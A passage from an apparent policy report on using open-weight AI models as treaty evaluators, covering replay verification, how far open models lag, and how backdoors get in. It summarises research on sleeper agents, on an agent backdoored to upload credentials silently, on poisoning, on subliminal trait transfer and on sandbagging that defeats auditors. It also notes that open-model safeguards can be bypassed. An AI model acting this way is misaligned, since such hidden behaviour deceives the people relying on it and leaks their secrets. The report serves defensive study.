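Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so that a state could check a run without owning or trusting the type of chip that performed it. In one test on a block of a 4-billion-parameter model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that an A100 computed. It did equally well on parts of the model for three other chip types, except for one step on the H100 with very short texts, where Nvidia's software uses a proprietary method. The program does not yet cover chips from manufacturers other than Nvidia, or mixture-of-experts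 models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the strongest models. An evaluator for a treaty would probably be a mixture-of-experts model, so the program would need to be extended to cover them. Repeated runs of several such models matched exactly, and Cankaya expects the extension to need no new kinds of arithmetic.

### Accepting a near match

Karvonen and colleagues allow for small differences between the recorded text and what a trusted copy of the model would have written. The operator and the checker use the same random seed. The checker then runs the finished text through the trusted copy in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it again, to see which token the copy would have picked at each point. More than 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, the checker measures how far the recorded token fell short of the trusted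 copy's choice, averages this over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the range for honest runs.

On three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the method could distinguish a 4-bit version from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. If the operator also saved short fingerprints of the model's internal values, two tokens were enough. Smaller changes were harder to detect when honest operators used different chips. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard test could reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of word choice when both sides used the same hardware and software, but not on a mixture of A100 and H200 chips.

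For an inspection, these results have two gaps. The researchers tested rounded weights, wrong settings and simulated software faults, but not a model retrained to answer one kind of question differently, which is what a cheating state would want. The verdict is also a single word, so if the trusted copy gave "true" and "false" nearly equal probability, a faked verdict could pass as an honest rounding difference. The internal fingerprints wouldn't reveal this because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Somebody could type "true" by hand and then compute genuine fingerprints for it. A near match is good enough for screening large numbers of routine runs, but the parties should insist on exact replay for the verdicts.

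### What happened to the nuclear instruments

Since the late 1980s, arms-control researchers have been trying to build a machine that both sides trust. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the attempts. CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, was one of the first information barriers. It analysed a warhead's radiation with custom software on a simple processor, without a general-purpose operating system, and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, used two small computers in a tamper-proof case to compare the radiation with a template from a trusted warhead, which had fewer than twenty numbers.

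Devices like these did so little that experts from both sides could hope to understand them completely. But the designers kept adding parts that only the manufacturer could examine. One later American system ran Windows XP, and Princeton's first barrier, from 2015, used a modern circuit board with a proprietary processor. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes the Princeton barrier as a basis for prototypes, not a device for use on real warheads.

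For their second Princeton barrier, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and rebuilt its circuit transistor by transistor. Its designers could hardly have hidden a switch in it to defeat an inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The computer takes two to three minutes to sort the radiation into twelve energy bands and compare them with the template. It detected subtle differences between laboratory sources, but the researchers did not test it on real weapons.

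According to Kütt and Glaser, no information barrier had won wide acceptance after almost thirty years of work. The warhead's owner has to be willing to use the device on a secret object, and the inspector has to be confident in the result, which may require taking the device away afterwards and dismantling it. But the device will have handled secret information by then, so the owner won't want to let it go. If the owner supplies the device instead, the inspector has no reason to trust it. Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that an owner who builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

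An AI evaluator can't run on a processor as simple as the Apple IIe's. It needs the kind of processor that the two sides have never both trusted, and its task is much harder to specify than comparing twelve numbers. Rivals that could not agree on a shared radiation detector are unlikely to agree on a shared AI server.

### Three machines that must agree

The parties do not need a shared server in the isolated room in Cankaya's working paper, where three separately sourced groups of computers must agree on a verdict. They need to inspect together only the parts that direct the signals, such as the optical splitters that send the same input to every group and a copy of every output to both parties. A splitter copies a signal through two strands of glass fibre fused side by side, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

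Each party can also keep the part it has to trust very small. In Cankaya's design, a simple device holds the output that the inspected party claims, while a fast commercial chip repeats the computation without receiving that output. Even a rigged chip can therefore produce a match only by running the computation. The simple device then compares the two strings of bits, a task not much harder than the ones CIVET and TRIS performed.

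This arrangement depends on exact replay. Without it, rounding differences between three honest groups could block a verdict and set off an investigation. The groups must also differ enough that one flaw cannot corrupt them all, which is difficult when all three must reproduce the same rounding. Three independently written programs that imitate the same declared chip would satisfy both requirements. So far one such program exists, and it works on small models. The states would also need a third party with its own source of computers and no reason to favour either of them.

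### How many runs to check

Replaying every run would take a lot of compute, so the parties would check a random sample. A run is false if the declared evaluator did not produce its output. The formula for sampling records applies here too. If a share *p* of all runs is false, *n* checks catch at least one false run with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*p* checks, which is again 300 if 1% of runs are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. The total number of runs makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. Each check must also reliably expose a false run, which is another reason to prefer exact replay.

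The checks can take little computing power. Cankaya considers 3,200 samples of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Repeating them would occupy about three large server processors for a day, or at least ten times as many if the processors also had to reproduce a graphics chip's rounding.

A zero-knowledge proof would keep the records off anyone else's machine, but it takes far more computing time. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one run of Llama-2-70B, an older open-weight model, took about 13.9 hours to compute and prove, although checking the proof took only 46 seconds. At that rate, 300 proofs would occupy one machine for almost six months. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model far too weak to be an evaluator, and about 86 for Gemma 3.

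Sampling works well against a state that cheats regularly and wants to avoid being caught, but badly against one that needs to cheat only once. If one run in 100,000 is false, checking 3,000 of them at random has a 3% chance of finding it, and that run might be the one that cleared a dangerous model. The parties should therefore replay every run that decides whether a model complies, and sample only the routine monitoring runs.

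Even a perfect replay confirms only which model ran. All three groups of computers would reproduce any mistakes in the evaluator's judgement, as well as any hidden behaviour that someone planted in the weights before both states downloaded them.

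## How far do open-weight models lag, and is a weaker evaluator good enough?

Researchers who measured the gap in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. A treaty's evaluator would be further behind, because the parties need time to examine and agree on it. A model that is a year or two old can probably run fixed tests and screen records well enough, but it may fail to draw out everything a much stronger model can do.

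### Four months or six

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it calculated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The 90% confidence interval for the 8-point figure is 7 to 11, so this is only weak evidence that the gap has grown.

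The two newer figures seem inconsistent. The best ECI score rises by about 14 to 15 points a year, so an 8-point gap should mean a lag of six to seven months, not four. The mismatch comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so an open model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

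Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, shows how the two rules differ. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had at best caught up with the frontier of mid-November 2025, more than six months before the study ended on 28 May 2026. But its error range overlaps heavily with Gemini 3 Pro's, so under the looser rule it can count as matching Gemini 3 Pro, even though it is probably weaker.

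The looser rule makes sense for someone who worries about misuse and wants to know how good a public model might already be. A treaty instead needs assurance that the evaluator is at least as good as some known model, so its negotiators should start from a lag of six months. Even that may be too short because, as Epoch notes, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

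### Tests that developers cannot practise on

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

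CAISI's method estimates an ability θᵢ for each model *i* and a difficulty δⱼ for each task *j*. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek V4 solves half.

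The gap varied greatly between tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on published questions, or on very similar ones, which raises scores on those questions without making the model equally good at unfamiliar work.

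CAISI belongs to a government that would probably be a party to the treaty, and it was testing a rival country's model. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. A wider comparison of 17 benchmarks had a similar result, with a lag of roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Faulty settings at the services that host open models may explain some of the difference between the two lags. The private figure is still the better guide to how an open model would perform as an evaluator, because a developer's confidential logs won't look much like a published benchmark.

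### The gap in hacking

A treaty might well limit models' hacking ability, and several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag in it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. The seven-month figure comes mainly from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps and about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence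 because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also didn't try special techniques to get more out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

AISI cautioned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model, significantly below the latest closed models. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to the news site The Decoder. In a 20-hour network attack, the leading US models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, according to TechInformed.

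Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the model six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of the ECI for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models. Even if both models can build such attacks, GLM-5.3 may be less capable at it than Mythos Preview was.

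### The newest figures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest recent lag, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Raschka counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a closed model first reached the same score, which is close to Epoch's strict rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which would matter to a party that refused a Chinese evaluator.

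The lag could lengthen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that it may reach nine months, because US export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to chips and closed developers are making it harder to train other models on their models' output (distillation). Long-term trends are also difficult to establish. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing all past models on a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because every benchmark is designed for the models of its time.

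### How old the evaluator would be

These figures describe an open model at or soon after its release, but an evaluator would be older by the time it was used. Suppose two states choose a new open-weight model that matches the closed frontier of six months earlier. Their experts spend four months searching it for hidden behaviour, and the governments then take six months to agree on the model, the prompts and the permitted questions. When the evaluator is first used, it matches the closed frontier of 16 months earlier. If the model under test is unreleased and three months ahead of any released model, the lag is 19 months.

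Only the six-month figure in this example comes from measurements, and the rest are assumptions. The process could be faster if the states agree in advance on how to replace the evaluator and start the audit as soon as the weights are released.

| | Slow process | Fast process |
|---|---|---|
| Lag when the weights come out | 6 months | 2 months |
| Audit | 4 months | 2 months |
| Agreement between the parties | 6 months | 1 month |
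| Lead of an unreleased model under test | 3 months | 3 months |
| **Difference on the first day** | **19 months** | **8 months** |
| **Difference after a year in use** | **31 months** | **20 months** |

At 14 to 15 ECI points a year, a 19-month lag is 22 to 24 points, about the difference between the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which scores 126, and GPT-5. The fast process would cut the gap to 9 or 10 points. Frequent replacement matters as much as a good starting model, because after a year in use, an evaluator from the fast process is further behind than one from the slow process is on its first day.

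The parties also can't start an audit until they have the weights. Developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to research firm RedMonk, cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Raschka's figures already include this wait, but a fully open model would start further behind.

### If the treaty slows the frontier

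The gap in ability is the evaluator's age multiplied by the rate of progress. A treaty that halved the rate would eventually shrink the gap from 22–24 points to 11 or 12, even if the two governments negotiated no faster. If the treaty halted closed development, open models that kept improving at the old rate would close their present 8-point lag in six to seven months. The states could then audit an evaluator for as long as they liked without it falling further behind.

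Open-weight developers would probably slow down too, though, either because the treaty bound them or because they had been learning from the closed models. Published weights can't be recalled once people download them, so an agreement that bars deploying models above a danger limit would surely bar publishing their weights as well. An open-weight evaluator would therefore have to stay below the limit it was checking for.

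The evaluator may not need to exceed the capability limit itself. The parties want to know whether a model is above or below that limit, so the evaluator has to recognise ability at the limit but doesn't have to measure how far the strongest model exceeds it. If the limit doesn't change, open-weight models can get closer to it each year. How close they need to be depends on what the parties ask the evaluator to do.

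### Fixed tests

Tests with automatic scoring don't require a strong evaluator. In AISI's network simulation, a script can count the steps that the model under test completes, and in CAISI's software tests, a script can check whether the new program works.

Consistency is a bigger problem. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that includes the American, British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes but no Chinese one, ran its first joint testing exercise in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The members found that small differences in method could change the results, even though they were on friendly terms and testing the same model. CAISI reports that its scores on one well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because its prompts, scaffold and limits on text length differ. A treaty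 would have to specify the prompts, scaffold and length limits, and the choice of evaluator would hardly affect the score.

### Screening records

An evaluator that screens records needs to understand logs, code and notes. How hard that is depends on the records, not directly on the strength of the model being developed. Rowstron's prototype auditor, which recognised every mismatched pair of paper and code, offers a rough standard. It ran on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a closed model from November 2025. Kimi K2.6 came within two ECI points of that model in April 2026, and Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released in July. Open-weight models have therefore probably overtaken Gemini 3 Pro Preview in general ability. @IT reports that RedMonk's analysts also use the closed models of November 2025 as a standard for "good enough" and think open models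 met it by July 2026 at the latest.

General ability doesn't guarantee a low error rate on this task. RedMonk also finds that closed models hallucinate (state invented facts) less often. An auditor that falsely reports a missing test result could start a diplomatic dispute.

The parties can compensate for missed violations by having the evaluator read more records. An evaluator that misses half of the violations needs twice as large a sample as a perfect one, so the 300 records in the earlier example become 600. The extra reading is cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, processing 100 million tokens in its network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although a TEE would add to the cost. But doubling the sample also doubles the false alarms, from about 15 in 300 records to about 30 in 600, and people would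 have to deal with each one.

Open models are also less likely to refuse the work. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used a GLM model instead, according to @IT. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. This is a danger in most settings, but it helps when an evaluator has to read a biological-weapons test and must not refuse.

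### Grading answers and transcripts

When the model under test writes free text, the evaluator has to judge whether the answer is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' judgements of answers with those of human experts. The AI judges did well mainly on questions they could answer correctly themselves, which is a problem for an evaluator weaker than the model under test. But reference answers made a large difference. With high-quality references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, agreed with the experts more often than GPT-4o, a much stronger closed model, did with AI-written references.

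Experts from both states could therefore write an answer key for the biological-weapons tests and have an older open-weight model mark the answers against it. The key would contain dangerous knowledge, so it would need as much protection as the developer's secrets. If the model under test found a workable method that the experts had not thought of, a weak evaluator would probably mark the answer wrong, and the parties would underestimate the danger from a model that had gone beyond human knowledge.

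Transcripts of long tasks are harder to grade because no answer key can cover everything that might happen in them. A model that fails at step 11 of an attack may lack a technical skill, or it may have the skill but lose track of its plan. AISI says the transcript alone doesn't show which. The distinction matters for a treaty because better software around the model might fix a planning problem within weeks.

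Language adds another source of error. In a later joint exercise led by Singapore's institute, members of the network tested two open-weight models in ten languages and graded the answers with both AI judges and human annotators. They found that the AI judges varied in reliability. An agreement between the United States and China would need an evaluator that grades Chinese and English transcripts equally well, and each government could test candidates for this domestically before the two choose one.

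### Drawing out full ability

An evaluator's weakness does the most harm in elicitation. Tests of independent work on long tasks are the closest available measure of elicitation skill. The longer lag in AISI's network simulation suggests that open models do relatively badly on such tests.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which the safety research firm Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could. If the trend continued, an evaluator 19 months behind could handle tasks only a tenth as long as the model under test could. It might still be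 able to coach that model, because giving useful advice is easier than doing the whole task, but this needs to be tested by comparing how much ability an old open model and a current closed model draw out of the same system.

Some elicitation is simple enough for any evaluator. In the Lyptus tests, raising the token limit from 2 million to 10 million increased the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. This required no insight from the tester. The treaty could require generous token limits, several attempts at each task and the best scaffold that either party knows of.

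Another option is to require the inspected developer to do the elicitation and have the evaluator check the records for evidence of a serious effort. The developer knows its own model better than an outsider does, but it has an incentive to stop early, and an evaluator that couldn't have done the elicitation itself may not recognise a weak effort.

### Spotting deliberate underperformance

A developer could train a model to do badly on the treaty's tests, and a sufficiently capable model might do so without being told. Researchers call this sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest in which a red team produced five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging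 models to imitate a weaker model convincingly.

A stronger evaluator might not have helped much, since skilled human researchers lost this contest. Further training worked best. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may be acceptable for a treaty, because the parties mainly need to know what the model can do and can argue about intent later. But further training requires access to the tested model's secret weights inside the inspected party's facility.

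A weaker model does worse in direct contests with a stronger one, but how much worse varies greatly with the task. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied games in which one model tries to oversee a stronger one, and estimated how often this would succeed if intermediate models could help bridge the gap. At a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, the overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates but only 10.0% of games in which it had to find a backdoor that the other model had hidden in code. That gap is very wide (the stronger player would normally win about ten games out of eleven), so these rates don't predict how an evaluator six months behind would do. They do suggest that the parties should test the evaluator on each job separately, because one that can follow an argument about the evidence may be nearly useless at finding something that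 a stronger model has concealed.

### What can make up for a weak evaluator

The easiest way to compensate for a weaker model is to give it more computing time. If an open model gained as much from a fivefold token budget as GPT-5.3 Codex did in the Lyptus tests, the extra tokens would make up for about ten months of progress at the rate since 2024. But the benefit can stop suddenly. In AISI's network simulation, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens. Extra tokens may not help a model that lacks the necessary idea, because it can use up a very large budget on variations of the wrong one.

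An evaluator with access to the tested model's internal computations could detect abilities that don't show in its answers. In the sandbagging contest, such methods looked more promising than reading the answers, but the red team's models could defeat them too. These methods would also require the inspected party to let a foreign evaluator read its most valuable secret, and the sealed machine to hold two large models at once.

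Human experts can write the answer keys, design the scaffolds and investigate the alarms. They are most useful before the inspection, when they can work with mock records and public models. Once the evaluator is inside the sealed machine, the limit on its output keeps the inspecting party's experts from seeing the transcripts, so they can't notice what it missed. The states could let a few experts from both sides read some transcripts in a secure room, but that would give up some of the secrecy that made an AI evaluator attractive.

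Narrow questions help a weaker evaluator more when it checks records than when it assesses a model's abilities. A model from 2025 can answer "did the developer run test 14 on this version?" about as well as a newer one, but no list of such questions will establish what the model under test could do with better instructions.

The parties can also allow for the evaluator's weakness when they interpret its results. If it gets a model to complete a dangerous task, the model has that ability, however weak the evaluator is. If it fails, the model may be safe or the evaluator may not have been good enough, so every elicitation score is a minimum. A treaty could set the alarm level below the actual limit and send every model that scores between the two to a joint team of human experts. To size this margin, the states could test the evaluator on public models that their own specialists have already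 pushed as far as they can, and measure how much ability it misses. The margin may be too small for a stronger, secret model, because the evaluator would probably miss more of its ability.

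## How could hidden behaviour get into a public model?

An evaluator that is capable enough for the job could still give false verdicts because of hidden behaviour in its weights. The developer could put it there deliberately, an outsider could poison the training data, someone could alter the weights after release, or the model could pick it up from another model whose outputs the developer used for training. Researchers have demonstrated all four routes in the laboratory, mostly on small models and often with harmless behaviour such as a preference for cats. None of these experiments planted a false verdict in a treaty-style evaluator.

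### What a state would fear

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The detector judges 90% of ordinary returns correctly, which satisfies the authority. But the company has secretly made it approve every return from a list of favoured people and flag most returns from a list of disfavoured ones. The company could also sell tax evaders a way to get a false return approved, such as writing "St." instead of "Street" in their address.

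In a treaty, a state would probably worry most that the evaluator would be lenient toward its rival's models. The rival's developer writes the records that the evaluator reads, so it could easily include a trigger that makes the evaluator report that the developer ran every test, even if it hadn't. A state would also worry that the evaluator would be harsh toward its own models, though less so, because it could appeal a false accusation. The trigger for harshness could be something the state's records would contain anyway, such as a company's name.

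The evaluator might also leak secrets through its tools, for example by copying files to an outside address. The sealed machine's output filter would limit any such leak to the agreed number of bits.

### A developer who plants it on purpose

The developer has the best opportunity to insert hidden behaviour, because it chooses the training data and method and can test the result before anyone else sees the model. Its government could order it to plant a backdoor, or a few employees could do so without the company's knowledge.

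In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that hidden behaviour can survive the training developers use to make models safe. One of their models wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The behaviour persisted after the researchers trained on good examples, rewarded good behaviour, and provoked bad behaviour in order to train against it. The last method could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

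In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) extended this from text to actions. They trained AI agents from two small open-weight Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agents did ordinary software tasks correctly, but once the system date reached 2026, they also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. In tests of 1,000 requests with this trigger, every version of the agent uploaded the credentials at least 99.6% of the time, and no reply mentioned the upload. Without the trigger, uploads happened in at most 0.6% of requests. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger agents scored about as well on average as the original model.

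When an unaltered model was shown the same upload in its own history, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The backdoored agents had therefore learned not to mention it, so an evaluator's own account of what it did would be poor evidence of its honesty.

Date triggers are a particular problem for a treaty because an evaluator could pass every test during the audit and then change its behaviour a year after the agreement takes effect. The states could prevent this by replacing every date the evaluator sees with a fixed one, but they would also have to think of every other possible trigger.

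### An outsider who poisons the training data

Anyone who can edit public web pages could try to plant hidden behaviour in a model, because developers collect much of their training text from the web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that planting a hidden behaviour took about the same number of poisoned documents across the model sizes tested. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size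 learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the training text would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

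Gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than leniency toward one country, though. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep planted behaviour, but they did not plant it during the initial training.

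Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the data. Across 161 training runs, none of their agents learned the hidden upload from fewer than 750 examples. They added the examples at a later stage of training, so the 750 figure is not directly comparable with the 250 documents, but it suggests that more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples.

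An outsider can't control the rest of the training, and may not know years in advance which model two governments will choose. But several developers might collect the same poisoned pages, so if the governments used a second model to check the first, both could have the same backdoor. The outsider could be a third country that wants the treaty to fail and doesn't care which side the evaluator wrongly accuses.

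### Someone who alters the file after release

An employee of the website that hosts the model could alter the weights, as could a hacker who breaks into the site or someone who publishes a compressed copy. The change can be very small. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, altered about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters in Phi-2 (about 0.0002%) so that a trigger made the model produce a particular short word. The procedure took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token always matched the original's.

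Tanveer's experiment shows that a party with the file can add hidden behaviour without repeating the expensive original training. However, eight prompts are a very small test, and producing one word is far easier than giving a plausible false verdict on a set of records. The procedure also gave mixed results across the 18 models in the study.

Hashes protect well against altered files if the states get the expected hash from the developer by a separate route. Tanveer points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file is no evidence that the model is safe, because it will match that file. Two states that compare their downloads can confirm only that the files are identical, and both could have been altered in the same way. If the states also have the developer's original, they can compare it with their downloads and find every changed number.

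If the states train the evaluator further for inspection work, whoever does that training could insert hidden behaviour, much as the original developer could. The states could do the training jointly, or each could repeat it from the same data and check that it gets the same weights.

### A teacher model that passes on its traits

Hidden behaviour can also spread through distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one (the teacher). *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that distillation was important in training DeepSeek's language model, and that OpenAI alleges ChatGPT was a teacher. A model can therefore learn from one built in another country, and its developer may not know what else it picks up from the teacher's outputs.

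In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model's outputs can pass a trait to another model trained on them, even when the outputs don't mention the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may say "cat".

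Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model passed the trait on to a student with the same base model, but not to one with a different base model, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If this were always true, a state could rule out subliminal transfer from most teachers by checking the evaluator's base model and which models its developer used as teachers.

Research in 2026 found that preferences can sometimes pass between different models through subliminal learning, though the effects are mostly much weaker than between copies of the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing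 Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) studied much smaller models and compared each student with control students whose teacher had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same model, the student showed the teacher's preference more strongly than every control in 97% of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When they had different architectures, this happened in 14% of runs, typically by 2.5 points.

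*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, reports no such transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for three animals. Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is within one model family. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of just a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues still saw it under full training. The effect can also depend on the instructions that precede a question. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when these instructions matched the ones from training, but in 12.9% when there were none.

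A backdoor might do harm in an inspection, and a model can acquire one from training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student with the same base model on number sequences from the teacher, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. The researchers chose this behaviour as a harmless stand-in for secret loyalties, such as a hidden tendency to support a particular government.

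A developer in the inspected country could not rely on a backdoor that worked a quarter of the time to get a dangerous model cleared. The risk also depends on what the student learns from. In several of their experiments, Dubiński and colleagues got stronger transfer when they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens as well as the tokens it chose. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern for backdoors that make a model refuse a request. A developer can compute all these probabilities for an open-weight teacher, whereas a closed service often supplies only text. An open-weight teacher might therefore pass on more hidden behaviour than a closed one.

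When a student model has the same backdoor as its teacher, the backdoor may have come from the training text. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), that text contained triggered prompts. Llama and Gemma models learned the backdoor from it almost as well without the backdoored teacher as with it, while the smaller Qwen student needed the teacher. Replacing a suspicious teacher would therefore not make the old training text safe to reuse.

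### What the undetectability proofs cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspectors with realistic computing power cannot detect some backdoors in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Their proofs differ in what the inspector can see, but they assume, as modern cryptography does, that computers cannot solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

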